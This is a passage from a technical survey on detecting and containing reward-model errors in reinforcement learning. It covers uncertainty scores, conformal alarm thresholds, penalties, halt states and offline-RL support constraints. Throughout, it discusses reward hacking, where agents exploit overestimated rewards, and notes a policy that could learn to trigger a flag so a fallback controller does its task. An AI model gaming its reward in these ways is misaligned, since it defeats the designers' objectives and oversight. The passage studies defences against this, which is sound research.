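H = Σ w·(z⁺ − z⁻)(z⁺ − z⁻)ᵀ + λI

u(z) = √(zᵀH⁻¹z)

The weight w is larger for comparisons in which the model gives the two responses similar rewards. *RewardUQ* drops w to save computation. Here λ comes from the prior.

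Fixed features may be poor, so other designs apply the Laplace approximation to the weights of low-rank adapters. An adapter changes a weight matrix by adding the product of two thin matrices. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, an adapter of rank 8 has 65,536 trainable weights, compared with about 16.8 million in the full matrix. The full curvature matrix for the adapter weights would still have over 4 billion entries, so implementations approximate it. The reward's variance is then gᵀH⁻¹g, where H is the approximate curvature matrix and g lists how much the reward changes with each adapter weight. Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024) used this method in *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* and reported less overoptimisation in best-of-N selection when they penalised the uncertainty.

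Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, propose a score that works with any reward model already trained. It needs only the features e from the model's last layer:

U = b √(eᵀM⁻¹e), with M = λI + Σ eᵢeᵢᵀ

The sum runs over all the responses in the training data, and b is a constant. The designer inverts M once, and each new response then requires very little computation.

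In the 0-to-10 example, let the features be the number 1 and the position, with b = 1 and λ = 0. The squared score at position x is then

U² = 0.2 + (x − 2)²/10

This gives 0.6 at position 4, 1.1 at position 5 and 6.6 at position 10. The score is high at position 10, even though the members of the straight-line ensemble agreed perfectly there. The score differs from the ensemble's result because the formula treats each label as noisy and measures how much the line could change if the noise had been different. An ensemble would show the same pattern if each member trained on labels with its own random noise added.

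The squared Mahalanobis distance for this example was D² = (x − 2)²/2, so U² = 0.2 + D²/5, and the last-layer score ranks the positions exactly as that distance does. The formula uses the features of the labelled responses but not their labels, which affect the score only by influencing the features during training. In the mislabelled variant, position 3 scores 0.3, among the lowest values, even though its prediction is wrong.

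Zhang and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the reward model's error is at most U plus a constant. The proof assumes an infinitely wide network, and the constant must cover any part of the true reward that the features cannot express as a weighted sum. In the 0-to-10 example, the constant would cover most of the error, since no straight line fits a reward that rises to 5 and then drops to 0. They leave the constant out when they compare responses, but they report that U does track the gap between learned and true reward in a synthetic experiment with language models.

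Their method can also understate uncertainty about features that the comparisons don't test. Suppose every comparison in the training data is between two long responses or between two short ones. Both lengths appear often, so length counts as well covered in M, but no comparison shows whether raters prefer long responses to short ones. H uses the differences within each pair, so length adds nothing to it, and the uncertainty about length stays as wide as the prior. A designer working with comparison data should therefore prefer H and measure the uncertainty of the difference in reward between two responses to the same prompt.

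When training the policy, Zhang and colleagues look for the single set of plausible final-layer weights that is worst for the policy on average. Taking the minimum over an ensemble can use a different member for each response, and so combine errors that no single model would make. Zhang and colleagues prove that their approach is less pessimistic than penalising each response separately.

### Refitting the model with an invented label

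Normalised maximum likelihood measures a model's uncertainty by how easily the model could fit a different answer. For a classifier that predicts success or failure, the procedure at a new state is as follows.

1. Add the state to the training data with the label "success", retrain, and record the probability p₁ that the new model gives to success there.
2. Do the same with the label "failure", and record the probability p₀ that this model gives to failure.
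3. Report p₁/(p₁ + p₀) as the probability of success.

If the state is unlike all the data, the classifier can fit either label, so p₁ and p₀ are both close to 1 and the resulting probability is close to 0.5. If similar states are all labeled "failure", the classifier cannot easily fit the label "success", so p₁ stays low.

*MURAL* (Li, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) uses this method to learn rewards from examples of success, in the same setting as VICE. Retraining a network twice for every state would be far too slow, so *MURAL* uses meta-learning to prepare the network in advance, and a single small update then approximates the retraining. For a classifier that treats each state separately, a state that the agent has visited N times, and that is not among the success examples, gets a success probability of 1/(N + 2).

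*MURAL* uses that probability as the reward, so a state the agent has never visited gets 0.5 and a failure state it has visited often gets almost 0. This makes the agent explore, which is useful while people or new data can still correct the reward. If the reward model were fixed, the same exploration would lead the agent towards delusions. A detector based on the same calculation would flag states with values near 0.5 instead of rewarding them.

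The same test works for the straight-line model. It adds a false label at some position, refits the line, and measures how much of the gap between the old prediction and the false label the new line closes. The new line closes 17% of the gap at position 2, 52% at position 5, and 87% at position 10. These fractions are U²/(1 + U²), so for this model the test also ranks positions by their distance from the labels.

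### Treating a reward function as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) applies Bayesian reasoning to rewards that a person writes by hand. It starts from the observation that designers choose a reward with particular environments in mind, so the written reward is good evidence about what they want in those environments but weak evidence elsewhere.

Let w be the true reward weights, w̃ the weights the designer wrote down, and φ(ξ) the feature totals along a path ξ, such as the number of grass squares it crosses. The model assumes that designers tend to choose weights that lead to good behaviour in the training environment:

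P(w̃ | w) ∝ exp(β E[wᵀφ(ξ)])

The average is over the paths an agent following w̃ would take in the training environment. Here β sets how reliably designers choose well. Bayes' rule then gives a posterior over the true weights w.

"Inverse Reward Design" uses a grid with grass, dirt and a target as its main example. The designer writes a reward for a training map that has no lava, and so never thinks about lava. Changing the true weight on lava doesn't change how good any training path is, so the written reward gives no information about that weight, and its posterior is the same as its prior. The agent draws several sets of weights from the posterior and chooses the path whose lowest total reward across those sets is highest. If the sampled weights for lava are −5, 0 and 5, a path across two lava squares could lose 10 points, so the agent goes around. In the experiments, agents that planned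 this way entered lava much less often than agents that followed the written reward literally.

The method needs features that distinguish lava from grass, or a model that can infer the difference from raw observations. Like a novelty detector, it would also make the agent go around new terrain that was harmless or was the best route to the target, because the evidence from the training map would be the same as for lava.

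## Setting the alarm threshold and deciding what to do with a flagged state

Distance, ensemble disagreement and Bayesian uncertainty all produce continuous scores, so the designer has to choose a threshold and decide what to do with flagged states. Known wrong predictions would be the best guide to the threshold, but they are scarce, so designers tend to use familiar states, where they presume the reward model is accurate.

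### Setting a threshold from familiar data

These familiar states should be held out from the training of both the reward model and the detector. Scores are usually lower on training data than on new data of the same kind, so a threshold based on training scores causes too many false alarms. In the 0-to-10 example, every labelled position is its own nearest label, so it scores 0, and a threshold of 0 flags position 5, the agent's best option. If we instead remove one label at a time and measure the distance from that position to the nearest remaining label, every labelled position scores 1. A detector that flags distances above 1 accepts position 5 and flags every delusion.

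This result is partly luck, because the threshold depends on how far apart the labelled positions are and not on where the reward drops. If the raters had labelled only positions 0, 2 and 4, the same procedure would give a threshold of 2. The detector would then accept position 6, where the model predicts 6 and the true reward is 0.

For larger samples, the simplest rule is to set the threshold at a fixed quantile of the held-out scores. The 95th percentile, for example, flags about 5% of familiar states. Another rule sets the threshold at the highest held-out score. This causes few false alarms, but a single odd state can determine the threshold, and collecting more held-out states can only raise it, making the detector more lenient.

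The conformal rule is a quantile with a small correction that gives it an exact guarantee. For n held-out scores and a target false-alarm rate α, the threshold is the kth smallest score, where

k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

With 199 scores and a target of 5%, k = 200 × 0.95 = 190, so the detector flags any state that scores above the 190th smallest.

The proof assumes that a new familiar state is exchangeable with the held-out ones, meaning every ordering of the 200 scores is equally likely. This is true if all 200 states are independent draws from the same distribution. Ignoring ties, the new score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 200. It exceeds the threshold only if its rank is 191 or higher, which has a probability of 10/200, or 5%. Unlike the chi-squared cut-off for Mahalanobis distance, this threshold works for any distribution of scores. By the same argument, the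 highest-score rule has a false-alarm rate of 1/200. With fewer than 19 scores, k is larger than n, so no held-out score is high enough to guarantee a 5% false-alarm rate.

The 5% false-alarm rate is an average over all the calibration sets the designer might have drawn. For sets of 199 scores, the actual rate has a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points.

Control tasks need more care because successive frames of an episode are nearly identical, so they are not exchangeable with frames from a new episode. Even a correct 5% false alarm rate per step would mean about 50 false alarms in an episode of 1,000 steps. A designer can instead record the highest score in each of 199 familiar episodes and set the threshold at the 190th smallest. A new familiar episode then has at most a 5% chance of containing a false alarm.

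Robot monitors already use conformal thresholds. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) surveys 114 methods for judging robot behaviour, including a failure monitor called SAFE. SAFE computes a running failure score from the policy's internal features and raises an alarm when the score first crosses a conformal threshold calibrated on successful runs.

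### What the conformal guarantee leaves out

The guarantee limits false alarms but not misses. A detector that outputs random numbers would satisfy it while missing 95% of delusions. Limiting misses in the same way would require 199 known wrong predictions. Flagging every score at or above the 10th smallest of those would hold misses to 5%, but only for errors exchangeable with the ones in the sample, and training a policy against the reward model will push it toward other errors.

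A change in the policy also breaks the guarantee on false alarms. Suppose the designer calibrates the threshold on states from an early policy, and the agent then learns to spend most of its time at position 5. If position 5 scores above the threshold, the detector flags most of the agent's steps even though the predictions there are accurate. Recalibrating on the new policy's states would bring the false alarm rate back to 5%, but this is safe only if someone checks those states first. If the new policy spends its time in a delusion, recalibration treats the delusional states as normal, and the detector accepts about 95% of them.

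The 5% threshold is also arbitrary, and the right level of caution depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. An agent restricted to labelled positions stops at 4 and gives up the extra point available at 5. If the designer is unsure about the prediction at 5, moving there yields 5 if the prediction is right and, say, 0 if it is wrong, compared with a certain 4 for staying. The move is worthwhile only if the prediction has more than an 80% chance of being right. For position 10, the chance need only exceed 40%, because the predicted reward is larger. But training favours overestimates, so the highest prediction is usually less likely to be right than the model's average accuracy suggests.

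### Why a reward of zero is not neutral

The simplest response to a flag is to set the reward to zero, as Xu and Denil do in PURL. This works if zero is the lowest reward, but not if ordinary rewards are negative. Suppose we subtract 6 from every reward in the 0-to-10 example. The best position stays the same, but the rewards at positions 0 to 5 now run from −6 to −1. If the detector flags positions 6 to 10 and we set their reward to zero, they become the best positions, even though their true reward is −6, the lowest value.

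The table shows where the agent ends up with each response when the detector flags positions 6 to 10.

| Response to a flag | Original rewards | Every reward lowered by 6 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 |
| Set the reward to zero | 5 | anywhere from 6 to 10 |
| Subtract 10 from the prediction | 5 | 5 |
| Substitute the lowest possible reward | 5 | 5 |
| End the episode | 5 | 6, where the episode ends |

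Reward models trained on comparisons are especially prone to this problem because their zero point is arbitrary, and researchers often set it at the mean reward. A flagged state then gets an average reward, so the agent has a reason to seek out flagged states whenever its alternatives are below average.

### Penalties and lower bounds

Subtracting a penalty avoids the sign problem, because adding a constant to every reward leaves the order of the penalised rewards unchanged. A graded penalty, λ times the detector's score, also needs no threshold. The designer has to choose the weight λ instead, and the right value may not exist. With distance to the nearest label as the score, the penalised reward at any position x from 4 to 10 is

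x − λ(x − 4)

If λ is below 1, this rises with x and the agent goes to position 10. If λ is above 1, it falls and the agent stays at 4. No value of λ makes position 5 the single best choice. If the distance is squared, any λ between 1/3 and 1 sends the agent to 5. But a designer who doesn't know where the reward drops can't know that squaring is right.

A lower bound, such as the lowest prediction in an ensemble, also takes account of the zero point, but it doesn't protect against errors that all the members share. The lowest reward the model can give is a safer bound. However, it makes the agent treat a falsely flagged state as being as bad as the worst possible outcome, so an agent that moves imprecisely will stay well away from good states near flagged ones.

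Dividing by the uncertainty brings the sign problem back. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, scores each action by

J = μ / (1 + λ(ασₘ + βσₕ))

μ is the mean value predicted by an ensemble, σₘ is the ensemble's disagreement, and σₕ is the disagreement among people rating the action. The experiments use λ = 2 and α = β = 0.5, which makes the denominator 1 + σₘ + σₕ. Suppose one action has a value of −6 with no uncertainty, and another has a value of −8 with a total uncertainty of 1. The second scores −8/2 = −4, so the agent prefers it even though it is both worse and less certain. Singha proves that uncertainty lowers the score only when μ is positive. A separate convergence proof covers a different rule, which applies a fixed discount only to the reward, not to the whole value.

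### The evidence for discounting uncertain rewards

Singha tested the method on grids where the goal pays 10, each step costs 0.1, and trap squares pay 4 although the true objective penalises them. On a 6×6 grid, trap visits fell from about 16 per episode to nearly zero, a reported reduction of 93.7%. On a 10×10 grid, the paper reports 4,289.5 trap visits over the last 100 training episodes for standard deep Q-learning and 274 for the discounting agent, a fall of 93.6%. Another table gives 141 and 10 for the same grid size and stretch of training.

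Avoiding traps is useful only if the agent still reaches the goal, and it may not have done so. On the 6×6 grid, its true return of −4.0 was better than the baseline's −19.8, but it is also exactly what an agent gets by wandering for all 40 steps without reaching a trap or the goal. Reaching the goal without visiting a trap would give a return of at least 6. The paper also reports an observed return of 9.1, which is about right for a short walk to the goal but hard to reconcile with the true return. On the 10×10 grid, the observed return fell from 165.87 to 1.23. Any episode that reached the goal would have had a return of at least 2, so the agent must have failed to reach it in some episodes.

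The simulated raters also made the traps easy to detect. One of the three gave ratings with a standard deviation of 1.0 on trap squares and 0.2 elsewhere, so the raters disagreed more on traps by design. The version that used only the ensemble's disagreement is a better test of the method, and it reduced trap visits from 16.2 to 4. When both kinds of uncertainty were estimated but the reward was not discounted, there were still 13.5 visits, so most of the improvement came from the discounting.

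The results on two simulated walking robots, Hopper and Walker2d, are harder to interpret. On Walker2d, the discounting agent's return stayed at about 110, while agents trained with two standard algorithms reached about 350. Singha treats the higher returns as a sign that those agents exploited the simulator, because a reference policy trained with a penalty on jerky movements scored 108.3. But well-trained agents commonly score in the thousands on Walker2d, so a return of 350 is weak evidence of an exploit, and the discounting agent may just have learned less.

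### Withholding a robot's progress reward

*RARM* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sets the reward for a flagged state to zero. It cuts a recording of one successful run into overlapping five-frame clips and gives each a progress value between 0 and 1 for its place in the recording. A network trained on ordinary videos then finds the clip that best matches the robot's latest behaviour. The robot earns a reward of 1 if the match is confident and the clip's progress value is higher than any the robot has reached so far. Otherwise it earns 0. Zero is safe here because the progress reward is never negative, so flagging a state cannot raise its reward.

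A match counts as confident if its score is at least

δⱼ = mⱼ − 0.5

where mⱼ is the highest score that clip j gets against any clip in the same recording. Each clip needs its own threshold because distinctive movements attract higher scores than uneventful ones. Comparing a recording with itself gives a best case and not a held-out sample, so the 0.5 of slack has to make up for ordinary variation between runs. It is not tied to any false-alarm rate.

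Yang and colleagues varied the slack on two simulated tasks, and success fell both when they removed the threshold and when they made it too strict. They also compared one successful and one failed attempt at folding a shirt. The failed attempt earned half as much reward as the successful one when they used the threshold, and 1.89 times as much when they didn't.

They then fine-tuned a policy on real robots with three sources of reward. The numbers are successes in 30 attempts after 90 training episodes.

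| Task | Before training | Success signal only | Robometer | RARM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening a drawer | 10 | 23 | 20 | 29 |
| Picking up an eraser | 5 | 20 | 20 | 25 |
| Passing an object between arms | 2 | 14 | 5 | 23 |
| Folding a shirt | 2 | 7 | 9 | 25 |

Robometer, which also scores progress from images, did worse than the plain success signal on the passing task, so an unreliable progress reward can be worse than none. But the real-robot tests did not include RARM without its threshold, so they don't show how much of its advantage came from withholding doubtful rewards. RARM is also cautious, like an agent that never leaves the labelled positions. A robot that found a different way to fold the shirt might not match any clip confidently and so earn nothing for its progress. Yang and colleagues leave handling distinct strategies to future work.

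If a trustworthy success signal is available, there is a way to use a learned reward without any detector. Krack, Jülg and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding DINO*, train a model to score camera images, but the agent's main reward is the simulator's own success signal. The model's score φ only adds a shaping term for each move from state s to state s′:

F = γφ(s′) − φ(s)

Over a long run, each state's score is added once and subtracted once, so only the starting state's score is left, and that is the same for every policy. Errors in φ can therefore slow learning but cannot change which policy is best. In the 0-to-10 example with γ = 0.99, an agent standing at position 10 would get 0.99 × 10 − 10 = −0.1 per step from the shaping term, instead of a reward of 10.

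The cancellation requires φ to depend only on the state. Krack and colleagues note that their φ depends on images, which may not show everything that matters, so the guarantee does not strictly apply. They trained agents on eight simulated tasks and found that agents could solve most of them only with the shaping term or the simulator's own detailed reward. Every agent failed at one task, an assembly problem.

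Their model can also estimate the probability that one state is better than another. With the simpler of two calibration methods, these probabilities were off by an average of 4.3 percentage points on new runs of the training tasks. They do not use the probabilities to withhold rewards, and they did not test the calibration on states that a policy had found by maximising the score.

### Ending the episode or handing over control

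Ending the episode at a flag stops the agent from going deeper into a region where the reward model is unreliable, and on a real robot it may prevent damage. Its effect on learning depends on the sign of the rewards, because the agent receives no reward after the episode ends. With the original rewards and γ = 0.9, staying at position 5 forever is worth 5/(1 − 0.9) = 50, so the agent has a strong incentive to avoid flags. If 6 is subtracted from every reward, staying at position 5 is worth −10 and ending the episode is worth 0, so the agent heads for a flagged state as quickly as it can.

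The remedy is to penalize the agent for ending the episode. A penalty equal to the discounted total of receiving the lowest reward at every step forever, here −6/(1 − 0.9) = −60, makes a flag at least as bad as any other outcome. The software must also treat the flag as a true ending. When an episode reaches a time limit, many programs add the value predictor's estimate of the rewards that would have followed, but after a flag that estimate is as doubtful as the reward. Even then, false alarms are harmful because the agent can never pass through a flagged state to reach a good one beyond it.

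Instead of ending the episode, the system can hand over to a fallback controller, which might brake or return the robot to the last familiar state. This response doesn't depend on the reward, so it also works after training, when the agent is no longer learning. But the controller has to cope with unfamiliar states, which its designers are least likely to have tested. During training, the policy should not get credit for what the controller achieves. Otherwise, a policy that is bad at parking could learn to trigger a flag so that the controller parks the car.

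Singha suggests, as future work, a rule that would have an agent defer based on the ratio of its uncertainty to the size of the predicted value. The problem is that this ratio depends on where zero falls on the value scale. Subtracting a constant that brings an action's value close to zero makes the ratio very large, even if the uncertainty is small.

### Asking a person and retraining

Every response so far treats a false alarm and a real error alike. A person can tell them apart if asked, and the answer becomes a new label that corrects the model. In the 0-to-10 example, suppose the agent has visited every position and always asks about the unlabelled one with the highest prediction. It first asks about position 10, and the answer is 0. If the retrained model joins neighbouring labels with straight lines, its prediction at position 5 falls to 3.3, which is now the highest for any unlabelled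 position. The agent then asks about position 5, and the answer is 5. After these two questions, it goes to the best position and stays there.

Singh and colleagues, who chose their questions by this rule, also tested the questions without VICE's automatic negative examples. In that version, the robot pushed the mug onto the coaster in 60% of attempts, draped the cloth every time, and never shelved the book. A classifier trained once and never updated failed at all three tasks.

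The robot asked questions at fixed intervals of 250 or 500 steps rather than when a detector raised an alarm. This made the number of questions predictable, at 75 in about 19,000 steps for the bookshelf. A detector with a 5% false-alarm rate per step would have triggered about 950 questions in that time, even if every prediction had been correct. Using alarms to trigger questions therefore requires either a much lower false-alarm rate or a fixed number of questions reserved for the highest-scoring states.

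In both methods, the robot has to reach a bad state before anyone can label it. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, tried to avoid this by asking about imagined behaviour before the agent acted. Their method, ReQueST, first learns a model of how the environment responds to actions, using recordings of random behaviour. It then searches for an imagined sequence of states τ that maximises

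J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

Here p(τ) is the probability of the sequence under the learned model, and J measures how useful a label would be. The search can produce sequences no person could interpret if λ = 0, and it produces only ordinary behaviour if λ is too large.

ReQueST uses four versions of J in turn. The first favours sequences on which an ensemble of reward models disagrees. The second favours high predicted reward, which exposes delusions, and the third favours low predicted reward, to collect more examples of unsafe states. The fourth favours sequences far from those already labelled, which helps early in training, when the ensemble's disagreement is still unreliable.

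In a simulated navigation task, the resulting reward model recognised every unsafe state, and the agent trained on it never entered one. The comparison methods recognised none, and their agents failed 75% of the time. However, simulated users gave all the answers. The method also needs an environment model that is accurate in unsafe states, and collecting random behaviour to train that model could be dangerous on a real robot. Reddy and colleagues suggest using safe demonstrations instead, but a model trained on those might predict badly in the unsafe states the user most needs to see.

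A person's answer also depends on what the view shows. In the mislabelled variant, asking the rater about position 3 again with the same poor view would probably get the same wrong answer. Liang and colleagues tested 27 robot evaluators on videos, some of which did not show the decisive part of the scene. None of the evaluators signalled that the view was missing, so a designer who relies on asking a person should include images from more than one camera.

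## Guarding value predictors against unsupported actions

Unlike a reward model, which learns from fixed labels, a value predictor learns partly from its own predictions. Its training target for an action is the reward received plus the discounted value it predicts for the policy's next action. This is called bootstrapping, and it makes a value predictor harder to guard than a reward model, because an error in the predicted value of one action spreads to the values of earlier actions.

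### How one overestimate spreads backwards

Suppose a task has three states in a row, every reward is zero, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The training data contain the moves from state 1 to state 2 and from state 2 to state 3, and the action of stopping in state 3. State 3 also allows a jump that never appears in the data. The jump's true value is 0, but the predictor happens to give it a value of 10.

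| Action | In the data? | True value | Predicted value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jump in state 3 | no | 0 | 10 |
| Move from 2 to 3 | yes | 0 | 0.9 × 10 = 9 |
| Move from 1 to 2 | yes | 0 | 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 |

A familiarity test in state 1 doesn't flag the move to state 2, because that move is in the data. If state 1 also had a well-documented exit worth 5, the agent would pass it up for the move to state 2, which is worth nothing. A guard therefore has to act on the jump before its value enters a target.

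The error shrinks by a tenth at each step, but each step can also add a new error. If every step adds an overestimate of 1, the total approaches 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99.

An agent that can act in its environment would try the jump, receive no reward and correct its value estimate. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a fixed dataset recorded by another policy, called the behaviour policy, and can't test actions itself. *Offline Reinforcement Learning as Anti-exploration* (Rezaeifar, Dadashi and colleagues, 2022) lists healthcare, driving and education as areas where collecting new data may be infeasible. Most research on unsupported actions comes from this offline setting, and much of it uses D4RL, a public collection of datasets from simulated robots and other control tasks. D4RL scores run from about 0 for a random policy to about 100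 for an expert. Most of the guards below date from 2020 to 2023, and current methods still build on them.

### Keeping the policy on supported actions

An action a is supported in state s if the behaviour policy β takes it there with a probability density above some threshold ε. The most direct guard considers only supported actions when it computes the target:

target = r + γ max Q(s′, a′), over actions a′ with β(a′|s′) > ε

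In the three-state example, this rules out the jump, and the move from 2 to 3 gets its correct value of 0.

When the best action is unsupported, the restriction leaves values below the optimal ones. If α is the most that any single target loses because of the restriction, the shortfall is at most α/(1 − γ). If the jump were really worth 10, the target for the move from 2 to 3 would lose 9, and the bound would be 90. The actual shortfall would be 9; the bound is larger because it allows for the same loss at every step.

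Wu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Supported Policy Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, turned this rule into a practical method called SPOT. They first train a variational autoencoder, a type of generative model, to estimate the density β̂ of the recorded actions in each state. They then train the value predictor in the usual way and train the policy π to minimise

−Q(s, π(s)) − λ log β̂(π(s)|s)

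The second term pulls the policy towards actions that are likely under the dataset, and λ sets how strongly. The policy network's architecture doesn't change, so the agent can later continue training in the real environment with an ordinary algorithm. Wu and colleagues reported the best results on D4RL at the time.

In theory, the density should exceed the threshold in every state. That would require an enormous number of constraints, so SPOT constrains only the average log density. Suppose the average must be above −2. A policy with a log density of 0 in nine states and −15 in a tenth has an average of −1.5 and passes, although its action in the tenth state is almost certainly unsupported. One such action is enough to start an error like the one in the example.

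### Lowering only the unsupported values

SPOT steers the policy away from the jump but leaves its predicted value at 10. Other methods lower the value itself. The best known is conservative Q-learning (CQL), which Kumar and colleagues published in 2020. Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Supported Value Regularization for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, show that for recorded actions, each CQL update shifts the value by

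−α(π(a|s)/β(a|s) − 1)

Here α sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the behaviour policy took the best action 10% of the time and a bad one 90%, and the new policy always takes the best one. CQL lowers the value of the best action by 9α and raises the value of the bad one by α. Both actions are in the data, so neither needed correcting. Classifiers that count the agent's own states as negatives have the same flaw.

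Mao and colleagues' method, SVR, changes only the predicted values of unsupported actions. Nobody has a list of these actions, so they compute the penalty as the difference between two averages. Let f(a) be the squared gap between an action's predicted value and the lowest possible value, Q_min = R_min/(1 − γ), where R_min is the smallest reward. Suppose the behaviour policy takes actions A and B half the time each and never takes C.

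1. Sample all three actions equally often. The average of f is (f(A) + f(B) + f(C))/3.
2. Sample from the dataset and weight each action by its probability in step 1 divided by its probability in the data, which is (1/3)/(1/2) = 2/3. The average is then (f(A) + f(B))/3.
3. Subtract the second average from the first. This leaves f(C)/3, a penalty on the unsupported action alone.

Minimising this penalty pushes the value of C down to Q_min. The values of A and B follow their ordinary targets.

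SVR also has a convergence guarantee. Suppose two value predictors differ by at most d, and each receives one SVR update. For a supported action, both targets contain the same reward, and the discounted next values differ by at most γd. For an unsupported action, both values become Q_min, so the difference is zero. Each update therefore multiplies the largest difference by at most γ, which makes the update a contraction. With γ = 0.9, fifty updates leave at most about half a percent of the original difference, so the predictor's starting value of 10 for the jump doesn't matter. For a policy that uses only supported actions, the values converge to the true ones on supported actions and to Q_min everywhere else. Mao and colleagues also prove that alternating these updates with policy improvement reaches the best policy that stays within the support.

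The proofs assume a finite table of states and actions and exact knowledge of β, but in practice SVR estimates β with a Gaussian model. If the model estimates the probability of A as 0.4 instead of 0.5, the second average contains 0.42 f(A) instead of 0.33 f(A), and the subtraction leaves −0.08 f(A). Training can then lower the loss by moving the value of A further above Q_min, which inflates the value of a supported action. SVR needs the density only at recorded actions, where it is easier to estimate, so these errors should be smaller than in methods that also need the density at other actions.

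Mao and colleagues tested convergence in a maze. They collected 10,000 random moves, then deleted every rightward move in the bottom-left 4 × 4 region. Ordinary policy iteration badly overestimated the values, and CQL avoided overestimation but failed to converge. Both performed poorly. SVR reached the best policy available without the deleted moves, but the best route used those moves, so its agent had to take a worse one. SVR's guarantee covers unfamiliar actions, and the method treats all of them as bad. BSPO, described earlier, applies nearly the same rule to the tokens of a language model.

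### Subtracting a novelty bonus

Agents that explore often receive a bonus for novelty. Rezaeifar and colleagues reversed this and subtracted the bonus, which they call anti-exploration.

The obvious place to subtract it is from the reward, but this has almost no effect offline. Training uses only recorded actions, and a well-trained bonus b is close to zero on those. In the three-state example, the move from 2 to 3 is familiar, so its target stays at 9. Rezaeifar and colleagues subtract the bonus from the value of the next action instead:

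target = r + γ(Q(s′, a′) − b(s′, a′))

A bonus of 10 on the jump now brings the target down to 0. The two versions lead to the same policies if the algorithm computes values exactly for every state and action, which offline learning can't do.

Random network distillation (RND), the natural choice of bonus, performed poorly for Rezaeifar and colleagues. RND scores novelty by how badly one network predicts the outputs of another. They concluded that it could not distinguish recorded actions from others well enough, perhaps because random networks pick out useful features of images but not of joint angles and forces. They instead used the reconstruction error of a variational autoencoder, and their results were competitive with the best methods of the time.

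*Anti-Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues, 2023) repeated the test on data from a simulated walking robot and got the opposite result. RND clearly separated recorded actions from random ones and from recorded ones with added noise, about as well as an ensemble of 25 value predictors. Nikulin and colleagues found one relevant difference in the earlier team's published code, where the predictor had two fewer layers than the network it was meant to imitate. A predictor that small may be unable to match its target even on familiar actions. But the earlier paper didn't list its final settings, so the cause remains uncertain.

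Agents trained with this better version of RND still did badly. Nikulin and colleagues suspected that the policy couldn't learn to choose actions with a low bonus, so they removed the value predictor and trained the policy only to minimise the bonus, which should have taught it to copy the actions in the dataset. But with most designs of the random network, the bonus stayed far above its level on recorded actions, and the policy's actions sometimes moved further from the recorded ones.

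The new design uses the state to rescale and shift the random network's internal activations, instead of joining the state and action into one long input. This let the policy minimise the bonus and copy the data. With a matching change to the predictor network, agents performed about as well as those guarded by ensembles, which could need up to 500 value predictors.

A policy with continuous actions learns by following the slope of its objective, so the detector's score must separate familiar from unfamiliar actions and also slope towards the familiar ones from wherever the policy is. AUROC doesn't measure this slope, because it depends only on how the detector ranks the actions. Neither team compared the bonus with the error in the predicted values.

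### Carrying doubt backwards along with value

Random network distillation (RND) does not flag the move from 2 to 3, because that move is familiar. The move's value is uncertain only because it depends on the jump. Disagreement within an ensemble of value predictors can reveal this uncertainty, but only if each predictor learns from its own targets.

Suppose one member values the jump at 10 and another at 0.

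| Target used by each member | Predictions for the move from 2 to 3 | Predictions for the move from 1 to 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Its own prediction | 9 and 0 | 8.1 and 0 |
| The ensemble's mean | 4.5 and 4.5 | 4.05 and 4.05 |
| The ensemble's minimum | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |

If each member trains on its own target, the disagreement spreads to earlier moves along with the error. If both train on the mean, they learn the same wrong value, and no disagreement is left to reveal the error. Training both on the minimum happens to give the right value here, but the members again agree, so nothing shows that the earlier moves' values depend on a guess.

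Ghasemipour and colleagues (2022) argued in *Why So Pessimistic?* for keeping the members of such ensembles independent. Nikulin and colleagues report that Ghasemipour's team also found that ensemble methods borrowed from supervised learning that use less compute did worse than fully separate networks and sometimes made the results worse. This fits the evidence from language reward models, where ensemble members that share a pretrained base also share errors.

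Experiments with SCORE support the idea that uncertainty about later steps carries back into the value estimates of earlier actions. *False Correlation Reduction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) compares penalising the uncertainty of the current action with penalising that of the next one, and finds similar performance. The simulated robots in these tests are deterministic, so the reward and next state of a recorded action are known exactly. Any uncertainty about that action's value must come from later steps, and SCORE's uncertainty estimates for recorded actions were not zero.

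### Sending unknown actions to a halt state

Model-based methods learn a dynamics model, which predicts the next state from the current state and action, and train the policy on experience simulated with that model. The policy can then exploit errors in the dynamics model as well. *MOReL* (Kidambi et al., 2020) adds an explicit detector to guard against this.

1. Train several dynamics models on the dataset.
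2. For each state and action, measure the distance between the next states predicted by every pair of models.
3. If the largest distance is above a threshold, mark the state and action as unknown.
4. When an imagined run reaches an unknown pair, send it to an absorbing state called HALT, where the agent receives a large negative reward, −κ, from then on.
5. Train the policy in this pessimistic version of the environment.

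MOReL's theory counts a state-action pair as known if the learned dynamics are accurate there to within an error α, so the definition depends on prediction error rather than unfamiliarity. Because the true dynamics are unavailable, the practical detector instead checks whether the learned models agree with each other.

The guarantee is easiest to follow if the dynamics model is exact on known pairs. Let every reward lie between −R_max and R_max, and let HALT pay −R_max. The pessimistic environment then never overrates a policy, because it replaces whatever follows an unknown action with the worst possible outcome. It underrates the best policy by at most

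(2R_max/(1 − γ)) × E[γ^T]

Here T is the step at which that policy first takes an unknown action. The agent chooses the policy with the highest pessimistic value, so it falls short of the best policy by at most this amount. With R_max = 1 and γ = 0.99, the bound is about 27 if the best policy first takes an unknown action at step 200, and about 1.3 if at step 500.

The bound grows by 4γαR_max/(1 − γ)² if the dynamics on known pairs can be off by α in total variation, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. With α = 0.01, this adds 396, while the best and worst possible returns differ by only 200. The bound then guarantees nothing, even though a dynamics model this accurate would be very good in practice.

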